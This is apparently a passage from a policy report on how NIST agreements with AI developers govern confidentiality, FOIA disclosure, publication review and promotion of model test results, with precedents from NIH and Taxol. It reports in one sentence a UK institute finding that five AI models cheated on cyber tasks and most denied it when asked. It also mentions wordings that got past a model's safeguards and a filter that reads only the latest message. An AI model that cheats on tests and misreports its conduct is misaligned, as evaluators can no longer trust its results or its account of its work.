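- information that NIST discloses with the company's written approval;
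- information that NIST develops independently, without using what the company supplied.

Independent development is likely to cause the most trouble in AI testing. Suppose the developer tells NIST that its safeguards fail when a user writes in a rare language, and a NIST team that has not seen the warning finds the same fault in an older, public version of the model. The contract would not stop that team from discussing its finding. But NIST would have to show that the team had worked without the developer's information, which is difficult if the same three people do all the testing. Separate teams and dated notes would make this easier to show.

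The contract is also narrower than the statute in that it protects only information the company developed "exclusively at private expense". It would not cover a tool that a developer built partly with a federal grant, although section 3710a would still bar NIST from disclosing any trade secrets in the tool.

### Contractors, other agencies and Congress

NIST may not pass the company's proprietary information to any other "person, firm, corporation, partnership, association or other entity" without the company's written consent. This wording clearly covers contractors and is broad enough to cover other government agencies, and the template makes no exception for either. Only NIST employees can belong to NIST's project team. NIST therefore needs the developer's permission before it shows confidential material to a company it hires to run its computers, or to a biologist at an Energy Department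 laboratory who would judge a model's answers.

The statute points the same way. When the government uses an invention under its government-use licence, it must not "publicly disclose" confidential information about it. The bar in section 3710a(c)(7) omits the word "publicly", so it arguably covers private sharing as well. A developer may be happy for specialists elsewhere in government to see its model, but it should name the agencies and contractors in the agreement and require each to accept the same duties. (Testing that involves classified information needs separate arrangements.)

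The template preserves employees' existing whistleblower rights. They can still communicate with Congress and report violations of law, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, and a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Suppose a NIST scientist finds that a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen and believes managers are ignoring the risk. She can report it to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, even if the evidence includes the developer's secrets.

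The clause does not create any new rights, however. If the scientist took the developer's documents to a newspaper, she would be in a much weaker position, because federal whistleblower law generally does not protect a public disclosure that a statute specifically prohibits. The developer's own engineers gain nothing from the clause, so what they can safely report depends on their contracts and on the laws for private-sector employees.

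Congress as an institution has better access than the public, because FOIA does not authorize agencies to withhold information from it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, the executive branch applies this principle to each house and to committees, but generally treats an individual member's request like anyone else's. At least one appeals court has taken a broader view. A committee might therefore obtain a test report that NIST had refused to give a newspaper. The developer could object that section 3710a(c)(7) separately prohibits disclosure, with no express exception for Congress, but NIST would find it hard to rely on that objection if the committee issued a subpoena.

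### A journalist's request

Suppose NIST staff write a set of test questions by 15 January 2027 and sign an agreement with a developer ten days later. They complete their tests of its unreleased model on 12 February, and the two teams finish a report on 1 March. A journalist requests the report on 1 April, while the model is still unreleased. The report contains nothing classified. Suppose also that the director uses the five-year power if the agreement is a CRADA, and that the agreement includes a promise to keep the developer's information confidential if it is an MOU.

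| Page | Contents | With a CRADA | With an MOU alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Title, dates and names of both teams | Release | Release |
| 2 | Developer's account of how it trained the model | Withhold while secret (Exemptions 3 and 4) | Withhold while secret (Exemption 4) |
| 3 | Equipment and computing time that the developer contributed | Withhold while secret (Exemptions 3 and 4) | Withhold while secret (Exemption 4) |
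| 4 | NIST's unpublished test questions | Withhold until 15 January 2032 at the latest (Exemption 3) | Probably release |
| 5 | NIST's scores for the model | Withhold until 12 February 2032 at the latest (Exemption 3) | Probably release |
| 6 | NIST's wordings that defeated the safeguards | Withhold until 12 February 2032 at the latest (Exemption 3) | Probably release |
| 7 | Joint analysis of the failures, finished on 1 March | Withhold until 1 March 2032 at the latest; longer for secrets the developer supplied (Exemption 3) | Withhold the developer's secrets (Exemption 4); probably release the rest |
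| 8 | Results of tests that the developer ran alone | Withhold while secret (Exemptions 3 and 4) | Withhold while secret (Exemption 4) |
| 9 | NIST staff's advice to their managers on further tests | Withhold the advice (Exemption 5); treat any results like page 5 | Withhold the advice (Exemption 5); probably release any results |

With a CRADA, the journalist gets little beyond the first page. The dates in the table are upper limits, and some information may come out much sooner. If the developer publishes its scores when it releases the model in June 2027, NIST can no longer treat the same scores on page 5 as confidential. The journalist would have to show that the published figures match the withheld ones, which Besson failed to do.

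Page 6 is the most debatable of the CRADA pages, because the wordings must count as commercial information. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 2023 that information must be commercial in itself, and that harmful commercial consequences are not enough. Damage to a company's reputation does not make information commercial either. But the same court had earlier treated safety reports on nuclear power plants as commercial, partly because news of safety problems could affect the fortunes of the companies that ran them. The wordings show how a product fails and what its engineers need to repair, so NIST should have the better argument.

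Page 9 falls under Exemption 5, which protects the government's internal deliberations, among other things. The protection for deliberations covers advice and recommendations but not ordinary facts, so NIST could not hide its scores by copying them into a memo. This protection can last up to 25 years, with or without a CRADA.

With an MOU alone, the developer's own information on pages 2, 3 and 8 remains fairly safe. The promise of confidentiality helps even if the MOU is not binding, because it provides the assurance of privacy that some courts require. To withhold the information, NIST would still have to show foreseeable harm, which should be easy for an unreleased model's training method but might be harder for a list of borrowed equipment.

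NIST's own findings are at much greater risk of disclosure. The closest precedent involves hearing aids that manufacturers sent to the Veterans Administration as samples when they bid for contracts. The agency tested the hearing aids and kept the results secret, and a consumer group sued to get the results. In *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Veterans Admin* (1969), Judge Croake held that no exemption applied. The agency had obtained only the hearing aids from outside the government, and had produced the data itself with public staff, expertise and equipment. He also found no trade secret in scores that anybody with the right equipment could reproduce. Almost the same reasoning applies if a developer lends NIST a model, although outsiders can't repeat a test on an unreleased model.

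Croake ordered the agency to release only one year's raw scores, even though he had found the scoring formula and the final ratings unprotected as well. He believed a judge could weigh the benefit of disclosure against the harm. Several appeals courts, including the one in Washington, have since rejected that balancing. A judge there who found no exemption for page 6 would have to order its release, however dangerous the wordings were.

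NIST could cite some court rulings to withhold a finding that revealed how a safeguard worked, such as a note that a filter reads only the user's latest message. In a 2004 case described in the Department of Justice guide, government inspectors had recorded the weight, colour, size, sugar content and moisture of a company's raisins, and the appeals court for the western states treated those observations as information from the company. That ruling is hard to reconcile with the hearing-aid case. In a later case, a court in Washington let an aviation regulator withhold its comments because readers could have worked out the manufacturer's confidential information from them. These rulings would help NIST much less with a bare score or a list of successful wordings.

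If NIST and the developer were already negotiating a CRADA when they ran the test, NIST could also cite *DeLorme* to argue that it had produced the results in anticipation of one. The argument would be weak if the parties had planned only an MOU. NIST could not rely on Exemption 5's privilege for commercial information that the government generates itself, because the Supreme Court recognised that privilege for information that leads up to a government contract, and NIST was not running this test to make a purchase. If the wordings on page 6 got the model to give instructions for a weapon, an official with the necessary authority might be able to classify them even after the request arrived.

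That would not keep page 4 secret if the questions themselves were harmless. Once the journalist published them, NIST would have to write new questions before testing another company's model.

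## Publishing the results

NIST's scientists may want to publish their findings without waiting for a FOIA request, and the company will usually want to read the draft first. A right to review lets the company object to the draft, while a veto lets it block publication. The difference matters most when the results are bad for the company, because it can use a veto for any reason, but under a right to review it has to find an objection that the agreement recognises.

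### What NIST's template allows

Under NIST's 2018 template, a party that wants to publish a paper or abstract about the project's inventions or data must first give the other party 30 days to review it. The same rule covers any other public disclosure, such as a blog post or conference talk, but not a private briefing to officials. The review is meant only to catch proprietary information or unprotected patentable ideas that the author has included by mistake.

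The clause does not require the author to accept an objection, so an objection is binding only where another part of the agreement supports it. NIST has promised not to disclose the company's proprietary information without written consent, so the company can veto any passage that contains some. An objection about patents normally causes only a delay. Once one party has disclosed an invention to the other, the recipient must keep it confidential until someone files a patent application or both parties decide against a patent. Inventors need this protection because, according to a NIST Q&A, publication starts a one-year limit on filing in the United States and rules out foreign patents.

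A developer cannot make NIST remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Suppose NIST's draft reports that a model completed 34 of 100 simulated cyberattacks, and adds that the model's safeguard failed because it checks only the user's latest message, a detail the developer had supplied in confidence. The developer can insist that NIST cut that detail, but not the score, which NIST measured itself. The developer may still argue that the test was unfair, and NIST would be wise to listen, but the template does not oblige NIST to change anything.

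The developer has a stronger case against publication before the model's release, because a report would reveal that the model exists and roughly what it can do, and the developer may have told NIST both in confidence. This objection mostly no longer applies once the model is released.

A disagreement over a draft goes to the signatories like any other dispute, and can end in termination. The template has no rule for what then happens to the draft. Termination would not settle the question, because the review clause, the duty of secrecy and NIST's right to use the project's data all survive it. A developer therefore can't suppress a paper by ending the agreement. A deadlock over tone or interpretation favours the publisher, who needs no permission. The developer has the advantage when it is unclear whether information is secret, because a NIST scientist who mistakenly publishes a secret risks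 prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act.

NIST and the company each review the other's publications before release, but NIST has fewer grounds for objecting. The template defines proprietary information as something the company supplies, so NIST can object only to the disclosure of unprotected inventions. If NIST ran ten tests and the model did well on three, the developer could publish only those three, and NIST could not use the review to make it add the other seven. NIST could instead publish the full set itself, after giving the developer 30 days to review it.

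### How long NIST holds results

NIST can also choose to delay publication, but does not promise to. According to the same undated list of questions and answers, NIST may protect the results of a CRADA for up to one year if its principal investigator thinks this appropriate. In "extraordinary cases" it may withhold publication for up to five years, but only if the laboratory's director approves and NIST determines that the delay is in the public interest. NIST's main CRADA page, updated in September 2025, mentions only the five-year limit, so the one-year step may no longer apply.

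NIST gives a commercial reason for its flexibility: a partner may need time to gain a competitive advantage from its investment in the research. That makes sense for a new alloy or a better sensor, where a year's head start helps a company to bring a product to market. It is a poor reason for keeping quiet about a weakness in a model that people already use. A better reason for delay in AI testing is to let the developer repair a fault before others learn to exploit it, and this should rarely take a year. (Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the maker about 90 days.)

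Under the public-interest condition, embarrassment alone would not justify the longer delay. But a director might decide that publishing bad results would make developers less willing to submit models, and that the public would lose more from fewer tests than from a late report. The worry is reasonable, since the testing is voluntary, but it could justify withholding almost any unwelcome result. The UK's AI Security Institute has accepted the risk of publishing such results at least once. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models the institute tested cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A finding about five models at once is probably easier for each developer to accept than a finding about its model alone.

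### Energy Department and Navy clauses

Other laboratories use the same 30 days but give objections different effects. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *LBNL Model CRADA*, a version of the common model used by Department of Energy laboratories, lets the other party send written objections "to be considered by the publishing Party". The publisher can consider an objection and reject it, unless it concerns information that the agreement separately protects.

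Berkeley Lab goes further and tells its partners that it will run the project as fundamental research with "no restrictions on publication". It does not intend to mark any of its own results as protected. One reason it gives is that it is part of an institution of higher education, and it also mentions its many foreign employees and students. US export rules are more lenient towards research that scientists are free to publish, so a secrecy clause could limit who may work on the project. The parties must also produce an abstract suitable for public release when they sign, and a final report when the work ends. NIST's template requires neither, so the public may get nothing from a NIST project except its title.

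The standard agreement in the Department of the Navy's *Technology Transfer Handbook* (2018) is more explicit about objections. It treats silence after 30 days as consent. It also counts sending a manuscript to a journal's reviewers as disclosure, so an author can't count time in peer review toward the 30 days. If a party objects that publication would harm patent rights, the party responsible must file a patent application before publication or by another agreed date. If the objection concerns proprietary or security-restricted information, publication waits until the information no longer falls into that category.

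The parties may also agree to treat protected CRADA information, meaning the Navy's own commercially sensitive results, as proprietary for up to five years. A company with such an agreement could hold back a bad test result for years by objecting to its publication. No other provision in these templates comes as close to giving a company a veto over unfavourable findings.

The handbook also offers an alternative clause that gives the government a veto. Under it, the Navy laboratory's intellectual-property and security offices must approve every publication, including the company's, that contains project data.

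| Agreement | Time for review | Effect of an objection | If the parties still disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST template | 30 days | Proprietary information stays out; an unprotected invention waits for a patent filing | Signatories decide jointly, or either party may terminate |
| Berkeley Lab model | 30 days | The publisher must consider it | An ombudsman may help; mediation after 60 days |
| Navy standard | Up to 30 days; silence is consent | Publication waits for a patent filing, or until the information is no longer proprietary or restricted | Signatories, then the Chief of Naval Research, then a federal court |
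| Navy alternative | No fixed period | Navy offices must approve every publication of project data | As in the Navy standard |

For testing AI, Berkeley Lab's terms best protect the public's access to results, but a developer with an unreleased model might refuse them. The Navy's standard clause gives more certainty about timing. NIST's clause falls between the two and relies more on the judgment of the people involved.

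### The AI consortium's stricter rules

An ordinary CRADA lets each party publish after the review. NIST's 2023 agreement for its AI consortium is stricter, because members may not release their own results before NIST publishes the collective ones. If a university group finished its part of a study in early 2026, it might have had to wait to publish at least until the relaunched consortium resumed work that August. As with the clause on inventions, outsiders cannot tell whether the rule survived the 2026 amendment.

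The amendment also added limits on what members may say about the consortium. Under guidance NIST issued in July 2026, they may use only a prescribed statement. In it, the member says that it is collaborating with NIST to establish a new measurement science for AI, that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any, and where to find the official notices. The guidance adds that "any further public statements should not be made" and that NIST will take "appropriate action" against members who go beyond the wording. The guidance does not define that action, but NIST could presumably terminate the member's agreement.

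Members may repost announcements about NIST's AI work on social media only if they originally came from NIST. Members must send drafts of opinion pieces to the consortium's staff, who will work with NIST's public affairs office to "review and clear" them. The guidance sets no deadline and lists no grounds for refusal, so this is much closer to a veto than the 30-day review. It is also unclear which pieces need clearance. The amendment limits statements about the consortium, which suggests that a professor could write about AI policy in general without permission. But the guidance refers only to "an external piece", so a cautious university might send NIST every piece.

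There are good reasons for some of these restrictions. With hundreds of members, NIST cannot check every press release, and a small company could easily present its membership as government approval of its product. Early publication could also expose one member's information to its rivals, or let a company announce only the part of a joint study in which its system did best. If 20 organisations run the same test, the combined result is much more informative than the first one published. A set statement and a common publication date address these problems with little effort and treat every member alike.

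But the rules cover far more than those problems. Someone who writes an opinion piece criticising the consortium's priorities must seek clearance from the agency it criticises, even if the piece reveals no secrets and implies no endorsement. Holding members to a common publication date is fair only if that date arrives, and a member that discovers a dangerous weakness may be unable to warn users while it waits. NIST has also published little about the consortium's work, so outsiders depend heavily on members for an independent account.

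The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. The same objection applies to measurements that the public can learn about only from the agency that organised them. NIST could keep most of the benefits by limiting the set statement to advertising, allowing opinion pieces that reveal no confidential information, and letting members publish if the collective results have not appeared by a fixed date.

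### Announcing that NIST tested a model

A developer that has let NIST test its model will probably want to tell its customers. Under the standard template, neither party may use the other's name on any advertisement, product or service related to the agreement, or imply that the agreement is an endorsement. The ban continues after the agreement ends. It does not stop NIST from naming the developer in a scientific report, since a report is not an advertisement.

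NIST has long had the same problem with companies that pay it to test or calibrate instruments. Under a federal regulation, eCFR's *Use of results or reports*, a result applies only to the item NIST tested, at the time of the test, and the customer must not suggest that it covers similar items. A manufacturer may truthfully say that NIST periodically calibrates its measurement standards, but it may not use NIST's results in promotions as a reason to buy a product. The regulation addresses NIST's customers, so it might not bind a developer that lends a model for research, but it is a useful guide to what NIST would accept.

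Under these rules, a developer could probably write in a model's technical documentation that NIST tested a named version for cyberattack skills in April 2027. The same sentence on a sales page would be riskier, because the template bars NIST's name from related advertisements even when the statement is true. A claim that NIST had found the model safe would imply an endorsement wherever it appeared. A press release announcing the model's launch is a harder case, because it is partly news and partly marketing, and the template doesn't define "advertisement".

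The date and version matter more for AI than for most instruments because a developer may retrain a model or change its safeguards between the test and the launch. Customers would then be using a version NIST never examined, and saying only that "NIST tested our model" would be misleading, even without praise.

The Berkeley Lab and Navy agreements allow promotional use of the laboratory's name with prior approval. NIST's template has no such exception, though the parties could add one. *Referencing NVLAP accreditation*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, does allow testing laboratories that NIST has accredited to use a registered mark to announce that status, and on reports of work within the scope of their accreditation. The mark refers to the laboratory, not to any product it has tested, and NIST controls its use. A single test of one model would be a much weaker basis for a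 mark of approval.

If the ban keeps the developer from easily mentioning the test and NIST does not publish, the public may never learn that the test took place. Either party may disclose the project's title, so NIST could at least choose one that names the model and the subject of the test.

### A calendar for a model that ships in three weeks

Suppose NIST and a developer have signed a CRADA on the standard template. NIST finishes its tests on 3 May 2027, and the developer will release the model on 24 May. NIST needs two weeks to write its report. Suppose also that the draft describes a joint invention, which the parties disclose to each other in writing on the day NIST sends the draft. The later rows of the table apply only if the invention or a decision by NIST delays publication:

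| Date | Step | Time from release | Use of the score to the public, if published then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2027 | Testing ends | 3 weeks before | Could inform debate about the release |
| 17 May 2027 | NIST sends the draft to the developer | 1 week before | Could still inform that debate |
| 24 May 2027 | Developer releases the model | Release day | Helps customers decide whether to adopt it |
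| 16 June 2027 | The 30-day review ends | 23 days after | Warns people who already use it |
| 17 November 2027 | Developer's six months to file a patent application end, and NIST may file instead | Nearly 6 months after | Helps only those who still use this version |
| 3 May 2028 | A one-year hold ends | More than 11 months after | Mostly historical |
| 3 May 2032 | A five-year hold ends | Nearly 5 years after | Historical |

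Under these terms, NIST could publish its results by the release date only if the developer finished its review early. Even if NIST sent a finished draft on the last day of testing, the developer's 30 days would run until 2 June, nine days after the release. To allow the full 30 days and still publish on release day, NIST would have to send the draft by 24 April, before the tests had finished. The developer has some reason to agree to a faster review, because its own launch documents need the same 30-day review if they describe the test data. But a developer that dislikes the findings can delay publication until after the release by using all 30 days, without raising any objection.

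The most serious loss therefore occurs in the first three weeks. Once the developer has released the model, a report can no longer help anyone outside the company and the government argue for a delay. The review does not prevent NIST from giving its scores to other officials in private, so the government can act on them in time, but the public and the developer's customers cannot.

After the release, some findings lose value faster than others. A score for one version loses most of its value when users move to the next. On 6 October 2026, the top two models in Vals AI's independent ranking, *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, were ones whose evaluations Vals AI had announced only in the last three days of September. If NIST withheld a score for a year, most customers would learn little from it about the models then on sale. A new test method, or evidence that a whole class of safeguards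 fails, could remain useful much longer because other developers can apply it to their own models.

The patent delay doesn't have to hold up the whole report. NIST could leave out the description of the invention and publish the scores on 16 June, or the parties could file a patent application quickly. A dispute about proprietary information is harder to plan around because the template gives the signatories no deadline for resolving it. NIST can reduce the risk of delay by publishing the scores in a short report and any contested explanation in a later one. It has published preliminary findings before, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment with the British institute.

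Retesting a model after release can make a late report more useful. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). With the same access in this case, NIST could repeat the important tests on the released version while the developer reviewed the draft. If the developer had repaired the fault by 16 June, NIST could report the fault and the repair. If the fault remained, NIST would still need to warn users, but it would have to leave out the wordings that defeated the safeguard.

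## Judging results from the record of past agreements

Forty years after Congress created CRADAs, there is little evidence on whether they get more use out of federal laboratories. Agencies count their agreements every year, but few researchers have tried to measure what the agreements achieve. The best evidence on particular agreement terms comes from NIH, which spent six years trying to influence the prices of drugs from its collaborations.

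### What the counts include

The latest government-wide figures are from fiscal 2020. NIST's *Federal Laboratory Technology Transfer Fiscal Year 2020* (2022) lists 13,271 active CRADAs at 11 agencies, 19 per cent more than in 2016. The Department of Defense had 6,962, the Department of Commerce 2,014 and the Department of Veterans Affairs 1,587. New agreements fell 22 per cent over the same period, to 3,937, so the total probably grew because agreements were lasting longer. NCSES, the federal statistics agency for science and engineering, noted in 2026 that NIST had not released a newer summary.

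Individual agencies still publish their own figures. According to the Department of Commerce's *Annual Report on Technology Transfer* (2025), NIST had 2,620 active CRADAs in fiscal 2024 and signed 1,212 new ones that year, 791 of them with small businesses. Most of these were probably not joint research, because the count includes instrument calibrations and accreditations of testing laboratories, according to a footnote. A factory that sends in a pressure gauge for calibration can therefore add as much to the total as a company that works with NIST's scientists for two years.

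The government-wide summary separately counts "traditional" CRADAs, which are formal agreements for joint research. Commerce had 458 of these in 2020, less than a quarter of all its CRADAs. Between 2016 and 2020, its total number of CRADAs fell by 31 per cent while its traditional ones rose by 37 per cent, so the total alone would be misleading about the direction of the trend in joint research.

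NIST reported 234 new CRADAs for fiscal 2025, compared with 1,212 the year before. The way NIST counts may also explain this apparent drop. It did not define the 2025 figure, but probably left out calibrations and accreditations. NIST put CRADA contributions for the year at $6.3 million, which is small for an agency of its size and suggests that most collaborators contribute mainly in kind.

Comparing agencies by their CRADA counts can also mislead, because a low count may only mean that an agency prefers another legal form. The Department of the Interior (2026) reported 31 CRADAs for fiscal 2025 and 2,965 other cooperative research activities. NASA relies heavily on Space Act Agreements, which it makes under its own statute, and had 2,004 of them in 2020.

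Even a perfect count of CRADAs would not measure their results. NSF's *Strategic Research Partnerships*, the proceedings of a workshop on measuring such collaborations, notes that the Commerce report behind the official indicators did not claim a link between CRADAs and outcomes such as patents. NIH had told Commerce that about 15 per cent of its projects produced intellectual property, with or without a CRADA. NIH officials told GAO something similar in 2003. At that time, 16 approved drugs and vaccines contained NIH technology, and only three of them had involved a CRADA. The others could reach the market without one because NIH can license inventions directly to companies.

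Licence income is not a much better measure, at least for NIST. Its 35 active invention licences brought in $66,596 in fiscal 2024, less than one scientist's salary. NIST mostly produces measurements and methods that anyone can use, so a successful project may earn no licence income.

### Studies of what agreements achieve

Suppose companies with CRADAs have twice as many patents as companies without them. The agreements may have helped, but companies with large research departments are also more likely to sign one. A useful study has to separate these two explanations, and none of the main studies does so completely.

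The most direct evidence comes from *The Influence of Federal Laboratory R&D on Industrial Research* (Adams, Chiang and Jensen, 2003), which studied 220 industrial research laboratories owned by 115 firms that made chemicals, machinery, electrical equipment or motor vehicles. The study measured each kind of contact with federal laboratories by how important it was to the companies' own research managers. Industrial laboratories for which CRADAs were important patented more and spent more of their companies' money on research, while other kinds of contact made little difference to patenting.

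All 220 company laboratories already worked with federal laboratories or agencies, so the results don't reflect differences between companies that deal with the government and companies that don't. Selection could still affect the results, because a company with a promising project and money to spend is more likely to choose a CRADA over a lighter arrangement, and it might have patented more anyway. The result on spending also partly reflects the requirement that a collaborator finance its own share of the work.

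In a 2000 working-paper version of their study, Adams and colleagues gave a plausible reason why CRADAs might have a real effect. The agreements have "real budgets" and shared costs, which oblige both sides to make an effort. If that is right, the benefit comes from the joint work, and an agreement that only gives a laboratory access to a company's product may not produce it.

In *Privatizing R&D* (1999; journal version 2001), Jaffe and Lerner studied the laboratories instead of the companies. They found that after the policy changes of the 1980s, the Department of Energy's laboratories gradually caught up with research universities in patents per dollar of research. Because scientists can raise patent counts by patenting trivial ideas, Jaffe and Lerner also counted how often later patents cited the laboratories' patents. By this measure, patent quality held steady or even rose, unlike at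 the universities.

This is good evidence that the laboratories responded to the new incentives, but it is weak evidence about CRADAs in particular. Congress changed several rules in the 1980s and extended CRADAs to contractor-run laboratories only in 1989. A patent also shows only that a laboratory had an idea worth protecting, not that a company used it.

Ham and Mowery published case studies in 1998 of CRADAs at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Case studies can show things that surveys and patent counts miss, such as why a project stalled or what a company's engineers learned without inventing anything. They cannot show what the same companies would have done without the laboratory, and a few projects at a weapons laboratory may not resemble agreements at NIST or NIH.

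Newer work has the same problem. *Overview and Analysis of Technology Transfer from Federal Agencies and Laboratories* (Link, Oliver and colleagues, 2019) considered both how technology leaves a laboratory and what it is worth to the organisation that receives it. But its data on how technology leaves came from the government's annual summaries, according to RTI International, the research institute that ran the project. Any study that uses those summaries has to account for the calibrations.

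A stronger test would compare companies that won a CRADA with companies that applied for the same one and lost, since both groups wanted to collaborate. Agencies could make this possible by recording unsuccessful applicants and following them for some years. The comparison would work only where several companies compete for an agreement.

### The NIH pricing clause

Laboratories often worry that a demanding term will drive companies away. NIH inadvertently tested this when its parent agency, the Public Health Service, added a "reasonable pricing" clause to its model CRADA in 1989. The clause expressed concern that the price of a licensed product should be reasonably related to the public investment in it and to the public's health needs. NIH could require a company with an exclusive licence to support its price with "reasonable evidence".

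The clause set no price or pricing formula, but drug companies disliked it. Pink Sheet, a drug industry trade publication, reported at the time that Merck was understood to have told NIH it would not join CRADAs that contained the clause. It also reported an NIH researcher's account that NIH was removing the clause from a CRADA with Pfizer to secure the company's participation. Both reports were second-hand, but they fit what the industry's trade association was saying publicly.

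NIH asked a panel to review the clause, including whether it should apply to every type of CRADA (NIH 1994). In April 1995 NIH's director, Harold Varmus, removed it. He said in NIH's announcement that the review had shown that the clause had "driven industry away from potentially beneficial scientific collaborations" without an offsetting benefit to the public.

The number of CRADAs NIH signed seems at first to support the view that its pricing clause deterred companies. NIH signed 42 in 1989 and an average of 32 a year over the next six years. After it dropped the clause, the number rose to 87 in 1996 and 153 in 1997. Conservatives for Property Rights, an advocacy group, used these figures in 2021 to argue against price conditions on other federally funded inventions.

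Love (2021), in *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH*, replied that most of the increase came from a new kind of agreement. In 1996 NIH began to sign "materials CRADAs", which mainly cover the supply of research materials, and it signed 121 of them in 1997. The number of standard CRADAs that year was 32, exactly the same as in 1995. Love wrote for Knowledge Ecology International, a group that favours conditions on drug prices, but he took his figures from NIH's own technology-transfer office. The five years on either side of the change compare as follows:

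| Fiscal years | Standard CRADAs | Materials CRADAs | NIH's total budget | Standard CRADAs per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1995 | 160 | None | $49.8 billion | 3.2 |
| 1996–2000 | 201 | 423 | $71.8 billion | 2.8 |

With the materials agreements included, the total almost quadrupled. Without them it rose by about a quarter, while NIH's budget grew by 44 per cent. (The first row includes nearly six months of fiscal 1995 in which the clause no longer applied, but that hardly changes the picture.)

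Love's reply refutes the claim that agreements rose sharply as soon as the clause was removed, but it does not show that the clause was harmless. Standard CRADAs doubled from 10 in 1987 to 20 in 1988, and doubled again in 1989, before the growth stopped. New legal instruments often spread quickly and then level off, but the clause may have helped stop the growth. The comparison with NIH's budget is also rough, because most of that money goes to outside researchers, who don't sign CRADAs.

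As Gilead's case showed, a materials CRADA can promise a company rights in future inventions, so these agreements were not quite the relabelled transfer agreements that Love took them for. Some companies may have signed one in the late 1990s to get those rights without any condition on price. Nobody can tell how many would have accepted the pricing clause, because NIH never offered a materials CRADA that included it.

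Other factors affected the number of CRADAs at least as much as the pricing clause did. NIH signed only 22 standard agreements in 2006 and 23 in 2007, fewer than in any year under the clause, although its budget was about three times as large and it set no conditions on prices. The number then climbed to 93 in 2017 and fell to 63 a year later. Given swings this large, a rise from 32 to 40 agreements a year could easily have had some other cause.

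The clause probably put off a few companies each year. That could still have mattered a good deal if one of them was Merck, since a count gives a major drug company the same weight as a small supplier. Because companies could negotiate the clause down, the episode is better evidence about the effects of a vague, flexible demand than of a strict one, which limits its relevance to AI testing.

### Taxol

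Bristol-Myers Squibb negotiated a weaker version of the clause in the best-known CRADA of the period. The agreement concerned paclitaxel, a cancer drug the company sold as Taxol. The company only had to agree to take public investment and health needs into account when it set the price, and it did not have to provide evidence that it had done so. GAO examined the agreement in 2003 at the request of Senator Ron Wyden.

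Researchers found in the 1960s that an extract from the bark of the Pacific yew acted against tumours, and NIH paid for most of the work that followed. By 1989 two studies had shown good results against ovarian cancer, but NIH could not get enough of the drug, paclitaxel. Making a kilogram took at least 10,000 pounds of dried bark, and fewer than 500 patients had received any. NIH advertised for a company that could produce the drug and bring it to market. Since nobody could patent the compound itself, NIH offered exclusive access to the data from its clinical trials. Twenty companies replied, four applied, and NIH's reviewers scored Bristol-Myers Squibb far above the rest.

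The CRADA took effect in January 1991. By April 1992 the company was giving NIH 50,000 free vials a month. NIH treated 28,882 patients in its trials over the life of the agreement. The Food and Drug Administration approved Taxol in December 1992. NIH had conducted or paid for five of the six studies in the company's application. By 2001 Taxol was the best-selling cancer drug in history.

GAO put together the following account of the money:

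| Item | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| NIH's spending on all research involving paclitaxel | $484 million | 1977–2002 |
| Part of that spending up to the end of the CRADA | $183 million | 1977–1997 |
| NIH's spending on trials that supported the CRADA | $96 million | Before and during the CRADA |
| Company's payments towards those trials | $16 million | During the CRADA |
| Value of the drug that the company gave NIH | $92 million | During the CRADA |
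| Company's spending on development, by its own account | $1 billion | From 1991 |
| Company's worldwide sales of Taxol | $9 billion | 1993–2002 |
| Royalties to NIH | $35 million | 1996–2002 |
| Medicare's payments for Taxol | $687 million | 1994–1999 |

Senator Ron Wyden's office (2003) compared the $9 billion in sales with the $35 million in royalties and blamed NIH's "lackluster negotiation" for the gap. But royalties were only part of what NIH received. For the trials that supported the agreement, the company provided cash and free drugs together worth $108 million, slightly more than NIH spent. This comparison probably makes the deal look better than it was, because GAO valued the drugs at the prices federal buyers paid, and they must have cost the company much less to make. The $484 million figure, however, overstates what NIH spent on the company's behalf, because it includes five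 years of research after the CRADA ended and studies of other treatments in which patients received paclitaxel as standard care.

The royalty was low because NIH had no patent on the drug itself. Its 1996 licence to Bristol-Myers Squibb covered only three methods of using the drug, which had come out of the joint work. The company thought the methods had potential but used none of them in its applications for further approved uses, and the two sides settled on 0.5 per cent of worldwide sales. Florida State University received a much higher royalty for its patent on a way to make paclitaxel from a more plentiful yew, which it had developed with about $2 million from NIH. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, the university collected about 4.2 per cent of sales, or some $65 million in 2000 alone.

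GAO accepted that the agreement had succeeded as a collaboration and had clearly benefited public health, since women with ovarian or breast cancer had few other treatments. But it thought questions remained about whether NIH had used its broad negotiating authority to get the best value on royalties and price. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, was paying 6.6 times as much for Taxol as federal agencies that bought it directly, compared with an average of three times as much for other widely used cancer drugs. NIH replied that it had judged the price fair on other evidence, which GAO could not evaluate.

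The timing of the negotiations probably hurt NIH more than a lack of effort did. In 1991 it held trial data that the company badly needed for approval, and the law allowed it to fix a royalty rate in the CRADA itself. By 1996 the company had its approval and was selling more than $800 million worth of Taxol a year, and NIH had only three optional improvements to bargain with. A tougher position in 1991 would also have been risky, because the other applicants looked much weaker and patients were waiting for the drug.

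NIH found another way to put pressure on Taxol's price. In 1992 it signed a CRADA with Rhône-Poulenc Rorer to develop Taxotere, a related drug that could compete with Taxol, and Taxotere won approval in 1996. NIH could do this because the Taxol agreement had not tied it to a single company for the whole class of drugs.

### Signs of a good agreement

GAO could trace the money because its auditors can see information that agencies must keep from the public. Even so, its account came out 12 years after the agreement began. Most CRADAs never get such an examination, so outsiders have to judge them by what the parties do in public.

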